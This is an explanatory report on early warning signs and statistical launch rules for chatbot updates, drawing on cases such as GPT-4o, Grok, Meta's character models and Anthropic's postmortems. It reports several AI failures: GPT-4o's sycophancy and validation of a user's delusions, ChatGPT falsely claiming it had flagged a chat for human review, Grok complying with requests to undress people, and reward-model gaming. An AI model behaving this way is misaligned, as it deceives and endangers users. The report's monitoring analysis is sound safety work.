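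Counting owners instead of agents would have brought the figure well below 1.5 million, although owner accounts aren't necessarily people either. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. It found that 30.9% had no followers, which the study treats as a sign of a disposable account, and 6.7% had names typical of automatic registration. Many real people use X only to read and have no followers, so the 30.9% may overstate the share of fakes. Among 22,020 early agents, 31% had names that came in batches, such as the same word with different numbers. Such a batch could come from one person running many agents, which the site allowed. To estimate how many people were interested, Moltbook would have had to verify its owners and count those with at least one agent that took part in a conversation that week.

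## Which warning signs appeared first

In each of the best-documented failures, somebody noticed a problem before the company acted, while the headline metric still looked healthy. A leading indicator is a signal that changes before the headline metric falls or most people recognise the harm. The table gives the earliest known warning in five cases.

| Case | Headline signal (source) | Earliest known warning | Who had it | Time until the company acted | Did anyone measure it? |
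|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | More than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours (outside count) | Abusive tweets, and instructions for producing more | Anyone on Twitter | Under 16 hours | No known count, but staff could have read a sample |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | 71% thumbs-up rate (Microsoft) | A user's complaint on 23 November 2022 | Anyone who read a public support thread | 12 weeks, until the five-turn limit | No known count of bad chats before the launch |
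| GPT-4o, 2025 | Test users preferred the update and were likelier to return daily (OpenAI employees) | Strange emails from users in March | OpenAI's leaders | 4 to 8 weeks, until the decision to withdraw the April update | No, because the test for sycophancy wasn't ready |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | App downloads up 72% (outside count) | Requests to "undress" people, from spring 2025 | A person who worked with the image generator | About 7 months or more, until the first limit | Only that person's estimate that Grok complied 90% of the time |
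| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, 2025 | 2,000 fewer calls a week (the bank) | Rising calls and overtime, according to the union | Phone staff and team leaders | Unknown, but the planned job cuts stood for about 4 weeks | Almost certainly, because call centres log their calls |

A longer time in the fifth column doesn't mean the indicator was better, because the time also includes the company's delay in responding. Grok's is the longest partly because the practice continued for months after people first complained about it. The March emails to OpenAI concerned earlier versions of GPT-4o than the one it withdrew. Expert testers warned about the withdrawn version before its launch, and OpenAI decided to withdraw it three days after the rollout began.

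Four of the five warnings came from people who had read the chatbot's output or used it themselves. The fifth, from the bank, was a number that companies routinely collect. A single email can describe a problem that nobody had thought to count, but an executive who reads it can't tell whether ten people or 100,000 are having the same experience. OpenAI also had findings about heavy users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries note appeared online in March 2025, the same month as the emails. By their account, the company started to connect the findings with the emails only after the April update had also gone wrong.

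To avoid relying on chance emails, a company needs indicators that it can calculate for every launch.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | When it is first available |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between measures | Difference between two scores that should move together | Before launch |
| Expert review | Average score that reviewers give a random sample of conversations, using a fixed checklist | Before launch for test chats, and days after it for real ones |
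| Targeted test | Share of prepared prompts on which the model shows a particular fault, such as sycophancy | Before launch |
| Rephrasing rate | Messages that reword an earlier request, divided by all messages | Hours after people start using the new version |
| Complaint rate | Complaints about one kind of problem, divided by users or conversations | Days or weeks after people start using it |
| Behaviour or distress classifier | Flagged messages or users, divided by all those checked | Before launch for test chats, and hours after it for real ones |

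### Meta's twelfth character model

The win rates for the twelfth version of Meta's character model showed a warning sign before Meta tried it on users. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version above its predecessor. The twelfth version's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from contractors, researchers and content specialists chatting with the model. A better model should have beaten its predecessor on both. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably.

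The accuracy of Meta's reward models is another reason to distrust such a high score. Suppose a reward model agrees with human annotators on a share $a$ of comparisons, and its mistakes favour neither version. If people prefer the new version on a share $w$ of prompts, the expected win rate is

$$W = aw + (1-a)(1-w).$$

Meta measured the accuracy of a reward model trained on data up to late December 2024 as 65% on live chats and 74.6% on prepared conversations. At 65% accuracy, the expected win rate can't exceed 65%, even if people prefer the new version every time. At 74.6% accuracy, a win rate of 70.7% would mean that people preferred the new version on 92% of prompts. Yet in Meta's tests before the public launch, annotators had preferred each new version to its predecessor only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward model's mistakes therefore probably favoured the twelfth version. This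 calculation is rough because the reward model that scored that version may have been more or less accurate.

Emoji use had also spiked in versions 11 and 12. Meta tracks the share of responses that contain emojis, because too many make a character sound formulaic. It also checks whether the responses its reward models score higher contain more emojis than those they score lower, which can reveal the problem before training makes it worse. But version 11 was one of Meta's most successful, with engagement depth up 18.2%, and a rule that blocked any launch after a jump in emojis would have stopped it along with version 12.

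After the twelfth version's depth dropped by 2.9% in the A/B test, Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines and training data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. Meta also set a 65% ceiling on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal.

The ceiling is sensible, but it is based on a single failure. Any limit between 65% and 70.7% would have separated that version from the successful ones. Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling and did well, but we can't infer from them how a version that scored 68% would have done.

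Meta called the twelfth version a failure because people used it less. If people had used a harmful version more, the win-rate ceiling would have caught it only if its win rate were also suspiciously high. The case is good evidence for comparing one measure with another, but it provides little evidence about whether win rates can predict harm to users.

### Expert review and the reviewers themselves

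Expert reviewers can look for harm directly, but their scores depend on the reviewer. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed reviews of 2,611 job interviews conducted by Zara, an AI interviewer at the recruitment company micro1. Reviewers watched recordings and checked nine areas, such as interruptions, delays and coherence. Each area's score was the share of its items that the interview passed, and the overall index was the average of the nine scores.

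Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May 2026 and scored about half of each batch from then on. A batch's average is roughly

$$\bar{y} = \theta + \sum_r s_r \gamma_r,$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's true quality, $s_r$ is the share of interviews that reviewer $r$ scored, and $\gamma_r$ is that reviewer's leniency. Giving half the interviews to someone 0.79 standard deviations stricter lowers the average by about 0.4, even if the agent hasn't changed. Zara's quality actually rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August, but the new reviewer's strictness hid much of the improvement. A lenient newcomer could hide a decline in the same way.

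Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. A company that replaces its whole review team at once can't make that comparison. It should also assign conversations to reviewers at random, since a reviewer who gets all the difficult ones will look strict.

Reviews go out of date too. Zara's quality changed even between recorded software releases, perhaps because suppliers altered their models or different people applied for jobs. Zhang and Esposito estimate that about five weeks after a review, the uncertainty about Zara's current quality was as large as the biggest change they saw after any release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes. Reviewers also typically signed off a score about a week after the interview, so expert review of live conversations is too slow to catch a failure like Tay's.

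### What users noticed about Claude

Anthropic has published two postmortems on periods when Claude's answers got worse, and both times users noticed the decline before the company's own tests detected it. Some users began reporting poor answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It started investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. One of these bugs affected a small percentage of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, between 5 August and 4 September and became more common from 29 August, according to the company's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025).

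The complaints began at about the same time as the bug but took roughly three weeks to become convincing. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company explains that its engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

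The next episode, in spring 2026, mainly affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The dates come from the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Released | What revealed the problem | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less before answering, unless users changed the setting | 4 March | Users said it seemed less intelligent | 7 April | 34 |
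| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction told Claude to write less | 16 April | A broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop | 20 April | 4 |

Internal use of the tool didn't reproduce the faults at first. Two unrelated experiments had made the deletion bug harder to find, and one of them, a change to the display, hid it in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers get.

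Behavioural data could have been misleading here. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, it added notices and a selector to show people how to raise it, but most users kept the new default. A team that only counted settings might have concluded that users were happy with the change. Anthropic reversed it because customers said they preferred the more intelligent setting as the default. Anthropic also believes the deletion bug made people use up their usage limits faster, so metered use could have risen because of the bug.

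The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the drop only when it ran more evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. Targeted tests can give the earliest warning of any indicator, since they need no users, but only for faults that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's targeted tests before the GPT-4o launch also gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy.

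### Making complaints easier to read

Sorting complaints by subject would make some faults obvious sooner. Suppose a product with a million weekly users usually gets 1,000 complaints a week, give or take 100. A bug makes the product forgetful for 10,000 people, and 1% of them complain. The total rises to 1,100, which is within the usual range. But complaints about forgetfulness, which normally number 20 a week, rise sixfold to 120.

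A complaint rate also depends on how willing and able people are to complain. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, examined the feedback tools in 32 AI products. Common problems included hard-to-find tools and unclear labels. If a company makes its feedback button easier to find and twice as many dissatisfied people use it, complaints will double even if the answers stay the same.

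Comparing complaints about the AI with complaints about something unrelated removes the effect of anything that changes both equally, such as a new contact form or a growing number of applicants. Support tickets about Zara's interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which supports the reviewers' finding that the agent had improved.

Measuring how often people rephrase their requests avoids some of these difficulties, because they don't have to find a form. This works well for detecting when an assistant misunderstands questions, as in customer service. But it would have been little help with GPT-4o's flattery, because someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to reword the question.

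Complaint rates also reveal little about how serious a complaint is. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe during long conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful new form of mathematics. He spent 300 hours on them in about three weeks, or some 14 hours a day, and would have looked like one of the product's most engaged users. When he realised what had happened, he contacted OpenAI's support team repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the replies were largely generic and suggested changes to his personalisation settings. ChatGPT had also told him, falsely, that it had flagged the conversation for human review. Someone needs to read a complaint like his straight away, even if there are few others.

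### Classifiers and Brooks's conversations

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and checked whether software could have detected the problem. In March 2025, two months before these conversations, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released classifiers for studying emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT, each designed to detect a particular behaviour in a message. He tested some of them on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They flagged more than 85% for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

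Adler told Fortune that OpenAI's classifiers could have detected the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler had left OpenAI in late 2024. Zeff says it is unclear whether the company was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

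The test shows that the classifiers recognise this behaviour in a conversation that had already gone badly wrong, but not how often they would raise a false alarm. GPT-4o agreed with many users in spring 2025, so the same classifiers might have flagged half of its messages in a harmless chat about planning a birthday party. Measuring the false alarm rate would require running them on a random sample of ordinary chats with the same model, and on other long chats that ended well. Calculating a lead time would also require a threshold chosen in advance and the date on which Brooks's conversation first crossed it.

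These classifiers still have a major advantage over ones that look for signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, because they measure what the chatbot does rather than what has happened to the user. Flattery is far more common than psychosis, so a test can detect a change in it with far fewer people. If a new version raises the share of messages with unwavering agreement from 40% to 45%, an A/B test with 80% power needs about 1,500 users in each group, with one message from each, compared with the 33,600 needed to detect a doubling of psychosis or mania. The company also doesn't have to wait for people to become ill, but it does need separate evidence that more agreement leads to more harm.

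### Scores that stay high when answers are wrong

Some automated quality scores don't fall even when nearly every answer is wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three language models track changing facts, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over 100-turn conversations. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with one correct answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when it could see the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies.

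| Measure | How Şenol calculated it | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that matched the correct one | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | Similarity in wording between three attempts at the same reply | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency | How often the three attempts gave the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Absence of contradictions between one step of reasoning and the next | 0.54 | 0.47 |

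Most of the accuracy was gone within 20 turns. Between turns 6 and 15, accuracy halved while consistency rose, though consistency eventually fell too. Once the model has recorded the wrong number of crates in a warehouse, it can reason from that number in much the same way every time. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current facts, the same model got 65% of answers right from turn 21 onwards.

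The models were fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and Şenol left out a stronger one because the questions were too easy for it. The best current models may therefore not show the same collapse in accuracy. But the stability score has the same weakness with any model, because it doesn't measure whether answers are right.

Checking accuracy directly works better, but one conversation gives too little data. If accuracy starts at $p_0$ and falls to $p_1$, a test that pools $W$ answers from each of $m$ conversations can reliably detect only a drop of at least

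$$p_0 - p_1 \ge \frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

The formula allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of catching a real drop. With a starting accuracy of 80% and 20 answers from one conversation, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. Pooling 6 conversations lowers it to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. Checking again after every turn creates more opportunities for a false alarm, and Şenol calculates that this raises the smallest detectable drop for a single conversation to 38 points.

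### Hindsight and false alarms

All five cases in the comparison of lead times are failures, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose 2% of launches are bad, and a signal fires in 80% of bad launches and 5% of good ones. These figures are invented, but most companies probably have a worse indicator. In 1,000 launches, the signal would fire in 16 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones, so about three-quarters of the warnings would be false alarms.

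| | Signal fires | Signal doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad launches | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good launches | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All launches | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The signal fired in 16 of the 20 bad launches, so a journalist investigating them afterwards may reasonably ask why nobody heeded it. A manager deciding before the launch, however, sees 65 alarms, of which 49 are false. With about one alarm in four correct, the signal is enough to justify a closer look at a launch, but cancelling every launch that set it off would mean giving up about three good ones for each bad one.

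The public accounts of the GPT-4o launch don't include how often OpenAI's expert testers had felt that a version was slightly off when nothing later went wrong. Their objection was strong evidence if they objected to one version in twenty, but weak evidence if they objected to half. The emails are hard to weigh as evidence for the same reason, since the leaders of a company with 500 million weekly users presumably get many strange messages.

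An investigator who searches through many signals after a failed launch will almost always find a "missed warning", even if none of the signals has any predictive value. If a company tracks 100 independent signals, each with a 5% chance of firing by accident, at least one will fire in more than 99% of launches.

Requiring two signals to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the signals are independent. If both have the error rates in the table, they fire together in 64% of bad launches and 0.25% of good ones, so about 84% of joint alarms are right. However, the company then misses 36% of bad launches instead of 20%. In practice, signals often share the same errors. For instance, two reward models trained on similar data may both give higher scores to responses with emojis. An expert's objection and a jump in a sycophancy score are more likely to be independent, if the expert hasn't seen the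 score.

### What a fair test of an indicator needs

The company should write down the indicator, its threshold and the definition of a bad launch before it knows the results, then apply them to every launch. Şenol followed similar rules when he tested the quality scores. He set the thresholds on conversations whose difficulty didn't change, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. To count as an early warning, a score's alarm had to come before the accuracy alarm in the same conversation, and this had to happen with several models, but none of the scores passed.

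Someone who hasn't seen the indicator should decide which launches were bad. If a company calls a launch bad whenever it draws many complaints, the complaint rate will look like a perfect predictor. The definition of a bad launch also has to include harm that leaves usage unchanged or increases it. Otherwise the test will favour indicators that predict lost engagement, like Meta's ceiling on the win rate.

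The hardest requirement is having enough bad launches. If 2% of launches go bad, a company needs about 1,000 launches to get 20 bad ones, or more than 80 years at one launch a month. Even then, if the indicator caught 16 of the 20, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. False alarms are easier to study because good launches are common, but small samples are still misleading. If an indicator gives no false alarms in 12 good launches, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

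Companies could pool their records, but they would have to agree on what counts as a bad launch. A quicker method is to use faults they already know about. OpenAI could mix the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew with a few dozen harmless candidate versions, remove the labels, and see which ones its testers and automated tests reject. Including the harmless versions would let OpenAI measure false alarms as well as detections.

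Anthropic has done part of this with its automated code reviewer. After finding the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, it reran the reviewer on the code changes responsible. The reviewer found the bug when it used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the postmortem doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged. Testing with known faults also favours indicators that detect old problems, so a good result is weaker evidence that they would detect new kinds of failure.

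## Statistical rules for watching a launch

An indicator helps only if someone has decided what to do when it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI had a popular update ready to launch and had to weigh good test results against its testers' doubts. A company can make such decisions easier by writing its rules before it sees any results. Each rule needs five parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of conversations in which the chatbot makes a critical error |
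| Population | Everyone who gets the new version in its first week |
| Sample | 1,000 conversations picked at random, which staff review without knowing the version |
| Limit | No more than 2%, after allowing for sampling error |
| Action | Go ahead, hold the release or return everyone to the old version |

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that promotes a release if it meets every threshold, rolls it back if any measure falls below a critical line (such as 70% of the target), and otherwise holds it for engineers to examine. Holding a release is useful because a small sample often leaves it unclear whether harm exceeds the limit.

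### Showing that harm hasn't risen

Many teams launch if a test shows "no significant increase" in harm. This is a weak requirement, because a small test rarely finds a significant increase in anything. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN test in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran to about 5% either way, and the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, so it couldn't show that page views had stayed the same.

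One measure in a recent test of a customer-support agent has the same weakness. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech compared an AI agent with an older scripted bot. Each answered questions about referral bonuses in about 17,500 conversations. The share of ratings that were negative was 18.8% for the bot and 20.4% for the agent, and the difference wasn't significant. However, only about one conversation in ten received a rating, which left roughly 1,770 ratings for the bot and 1,560 for the agent. By a rough calculation, those numbers are compatible with no increase and with an increase of nearly 4 percentage points.

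A stronger test starts with a margin $m$, the largest increase in harm that the company will accept. The new version passes only if the upper confidence limit on the increase is below the margin:

$$\hat d + 1.64 \times SE < m.$$

Here $\hat d$ is the measured increase and $SE$ is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the true increase equals the margin, the version has a 5% chance of passing. With a margin of 2 points for negative ratings, T-Tech's agent would have failed, because $1.6 + 1.64 \times 1.38$ is about 3.9. Failing would show only that the test hadn't ruled out an unacceptable increase, not that customers liked the agent less.

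The two tests can lead to very different decisions. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that was good for 31 groups of tasks or users but harmed one group by a tenth more than the limit. A rule that blocked updates only for statistically significant harm let this one through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. Many of those mistakes would have mattered little because the harm was so close to the limit. But in another of their examples, the harm was four times the limit, and the first rule still let the update through 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

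The stronger test also blocks safe updates when there is too little data. In a small digit-recognition experiment, Zhang and colleagues' procedure kept the old model every time, even in a follow-up where the candidates had better average accuracy. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a serious error with either version, and the margin is half a percentage point. The company would need to review about 4,900 conversations per group for an 80% chance of passing, and far more if the harm is rarer and the margin is smaller to match.

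Testing many candidates on the same data makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, at least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A company can also choose one candidate using separate data and give only that one the final test.

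### The support agent's 5% ceiling

Some limits are absolute. T-Tech, for example, required critical errors to stay below 5%, whatever the old bot's rate was. Professional assessors reviewed 722 segments of the agent's conversations and found critical errors in about five of them (0.7%). The 95% confidence interval was 0.3% to 1.6%, so sampling error can't plausibly explain why the agent passed.

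It is harder to say whether 5% was a sensible ceiling. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix on the live tests gives a reason for the number. In an earlier trial, all three of T-Tech's own candidates had passed, including one with a critical-error rate of 3.1%, so the ceiling did not separate them. T-Tech compared the three and chose the safest, which had a rate of 0.9%.

If each conversation counts as one segment, a 5% rate would have meant about 890 critical errors in the agent's 17,745 conversations during the eight-day test, and a 0.7% rate would have meant about 120. The sample was already large enough to support a 2% ceiling.

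The right ceiling depends on how much harm an error can do. This agent could look up information but couldn't change anything in a customer's account, so many of its mistakes may have led to nothing worse than a missed bonus. The same 5% ceiling would be far too high for advice about medication. A company could also base its ceiling on the error rate of human staff or of the system it is replacing, but the published comparison gives no critical-error rate for the old bot.

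The definition of an error also matters. Stoianov and colleagues did not tell assessors which system they were reviewing, and counted an error category only if at least three of five assessors chose it. About 95% of items met that threshold, which would leave roughly 36 of the 722 in dispute. If ten of those contained critical errors, the critical error rate would triple to about 2%. The agent would still pass, but under a stricter ceiling the result might depend on how the company counts disputed cases, so the rule should specify that too.

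An agent that passes a test before launch still needs checking afterwards. In the first 25 days after launch, assessors recorded errors in 12.1% of reviewed consultations, compared with 9.3% during the test. The customers and review samples may have differed, so the agent hadn't necessarily got worse. The 12.1% includes minor errors, so it doesn't show whether critical errors stayed below 5%.

### Combining benefits and guardrails

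T-Tech wanted the agent to close more conversations without a human as well as to avoid critical errors. It did both, raising the share closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%. Larger companies have to combine many more measures. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music service Spotify, where all three worked. A change should go ahead only if it meets four conditions:

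1. At least one success metric improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No metric gets significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment itself fails, such as a check that the groups have the planned sizes.

The first condition creates a risk of false success, because each additional success metric is another chance for an apparent improvement to arise by luck. Spotify therefore divides its 5% error rate by the number of success metrics, so if there are two, each is tested at 2.5%.

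The guardrails don't need this correction. A change has to pass every guardrail's test, and one that harms a metric too much has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, however many others there are. But adding guardrails makes harmless changes more likely to fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. To keep the overall chance at 80% or more, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 20% miss rate by eleven, for the ten guardrails and the success test. Each test then needs a 98% chance of passing, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance.

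Spotify's guide to guardrail metrics calls missing a real regression the main risk. The second condition guards against that risk well, but the third is only the weak "no significant increase" test. An example in the 2024 paper applies only the third condition to the share of users who experience a crash. A chatbot company that copied this rule should treat every serious harm as a guardrail with its own margin.

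*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) applied the decision rule for success metrics and guardrails to 1,296 Spotify experiments. Correcting for several success metrics reduced the share of comparisons that qualified for launch from 32.3% to 23.1%. The sample included rollouts, which teams use when they already intend to launch and only want to check for harm. Rollouts have guardrails but no success metrics, so they provide no evidence that the change helps anyone.

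Airbnb relies more on human review. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), its system refers an experiment to the affected teams if an important metric falls by more than a threshold $t$. The standard error must be below a set fraction of $t$, such as 0.8, so that teams don't end the experiment too early. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any significant fall triggers a review. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb eventually stopped about five of them.

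The table shows the chance that a change goes ahead without review under Airbnb's threshold and under each of the other two tests, for a single metric with a standard error of $0.8t$.

| True fall in the metric | Only a significant fall triggers review | An estimated fall above $t$ triggers review | Non-inferiority test with margin $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 89% | 35% |
| $t$ | 65% | 50% | 5% |
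| $2t$ | 20% | 11% | 0.2% |

Airbnb's threshold seems a reasonable compromise for a metric like page-loading time. For a chatbot that might encourage self-harm, the last column is much safer, but the company would need a larger sample to avoid reviewing two-thirds of harmless changes. Airbnb can also raise $t$ for experiments that cover fewer users, so that they take about as long as larger ones. That would be a poor policy for serious harm, because the smallest tests would allow the largest increases in harm.

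### Why daily checks need a different test

These calculations assume that the company checks the result once, at a planned time. Staff usually check every day so they can stop a bad launch quickly, but each check gives random variation another chance to trigger a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and a team checks it at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Extending a guardrail test until it passes is just as misleading, because each extension gives a harmful version another chance to pass.

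Spotify mostly uses group sequential tests, which divide the permitted error rate among several checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) explains the methods Netflix uses to monitor small releases continuously without raising the false-alarm rate. Software can then stop a bad release automatically.

The sequential probability ratio test, one of the simplest methods, keeps a running score. Suppose a company accepts harm in 0.1% of conversations and wants to detect a rate of 0.3%. It will tolerate a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the higher rate.

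1. Start the score at zero and review randomly chosen conversations one at a time.
2. For each harmful conversation, add $\ln(0.003/0.001) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10.
3. For each harmless one, add $\ln(0.997/0.999)$, which subtracts about 0.002.
4. Stop the launch if the score reaches $\ln(0.90/0.01) = \ln 90$, or about 4.50.
5. Accept the lower rate if the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.99)$, or about −2.29.
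6. Otherwise, review another conversation.

A harmful conversation carries much more weight than a harmless one because it is three times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, while a harmless one is almost equally likely at either. Reviewers can use a table instead of calculating logarithms.

| Harmful conversations found | Stop the launch if found within | Accept the lower rate if there are no more after |
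|---|---|---|
| 0 | | about 1,150 conversations |
| 2 | | about 2,250 |
| 4 | | about 3,350 |
| 5 | 500 conversations | about 3,900 |
| 6 | about 1,050 | about 4,450 |
| 8 | about 2,150 | about 5,550 |

If the true rate is 0.3%, the test ends after roughly 2,900 reviewed conversations on average, usually with a decision to stop the launch. That figure comes from a standard approximation and is somewhat low, because it ignores how far the last harmful case pushes the score past the limit. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average is about 2,500. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need around 6,000 conversations.

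The test is much less decisive when the true rate of harm lies between the two rates. At 0.2%, it needs more than 4,000 conversations on average and is almost as likely to stop the launch as to accept it. The test also assumes that reviewers recognise the harm and that no single user supplies many of the conversations.

A company that watches several harms has to correct for the higher chance of a false alarm, since an alarm on any one harm can stop the launch. Schultzberg notes that decisions to abort need a correction across all metrics, unlike decisions to ship. With 20 measures and the same overall false-alarm rate of 1%, each test would stop at $\ln 1{,}800$, or about 7.5. Reaching that threshold takes at least seven harmful cases instead of five.

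### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault affects before the company finds it. Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day and an update raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If reviewers need two days to detect the increase, a full release causes 40,000 additional harmful conversations, while a release to 1% of users causes 400.

Engineers already release software this way to find technical faults. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes "canary" tests, in which companies such as Netflix first give a new version to a tiny random group. If that group gets more errors, the company halts the release and restores the previous version. Airbnb limits its near-real-time checks to the first 24 hours of an experiment, after which staff rely on slower but more comprehensive results (Lin,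 Ramasamy and colleagues, *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*).

Crashes show up in the logs within minutes, but judging whether a chatbot's advice was harmful takes longer because a person has to review it. If a review takes two minutes, 2,900 reviews take nearly 100 hours, or about a working day for twelve people. The rollout schedule should therefore depend on completed reviews. A rule that expands the rollout from 1% to 10% of users after 24 hours gives little protection if staff have read only 50 conversations by then.

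The first group should also be a random sample of the people who will eventually get the update. Employees and enthusiastic volunteers may use the product differently from a lonely teenager or someone who is becoming ill.

### Keeping some users on an older version

Detecting harm that takes months to develop requires keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought changes rarely look good in a short test and turn out badly later, or the reverse. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

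The exceptions are closer to chatbot failures. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

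Like clickbait, flattery may please people at first and tire them later. But the Facebook and YouTube results are about activity, and a chatbot might harm people who keep using it. A holdout for an AI model should therefore compare harm as well as use, for instance through surveys or reviews of conversations after one, three and six months. The company should decide in advance what difference would make it withdraw the update.

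Holdouts are expensive because the company has to maintain two versions. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that the treatment often changes during a long experiment. If everyone else gets a new model every month, a six-month holdout measures the combined effect of six updates without showing which one caused a problem. Urgent safety fixes have to go to both groups, so the comparison can't measure what those fixes achieve.

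A company can get part of the benefit more cheaply by keeping an old model for offline tests. If it compares every candidate with that same model and sets one margin for the total increase, small changes are less likely to add up unnoticed, as they may have in GPT-4o.

Both models should answer the same prompts. Both tend to score lower on difficult prompts, so part of the random variation cancels out when the company compares their scores. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, then 1,000 shared prompts give as precise a comparison as 2,500 separate prompts for each model. Prepared prompts can't show how people change over months of use, so they don't replace a live holdout.

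### When everyone gets the update at once

If a company updates a chatbot for everyone on the same day, it has no control group. A before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of advertising, news coverage and the season. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a way to recover some information about the update's effect. The method uses the fact that an update rarely improves every skill equally and that people use a chatbot for different tasks.

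The method first records how each person divides their use between tasks before the update. These shares $w_{ic}$ then stay fixed, so they can't reflect people's reactions to the new version. Human raters score the quality $q_{cv}$ of each version $v$ on each kind of task $c$. The quality that user $i$ experiences is

$$Q_{iv} = \sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{cv}.$$

Suppose a version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing experiences an average quality of 4.28, while someone with the opposite split experiences 3.90. The method subtracts the average for all users of that version from each person's score, then estimates whether people with higher scores are more active than similar people with lower ones.

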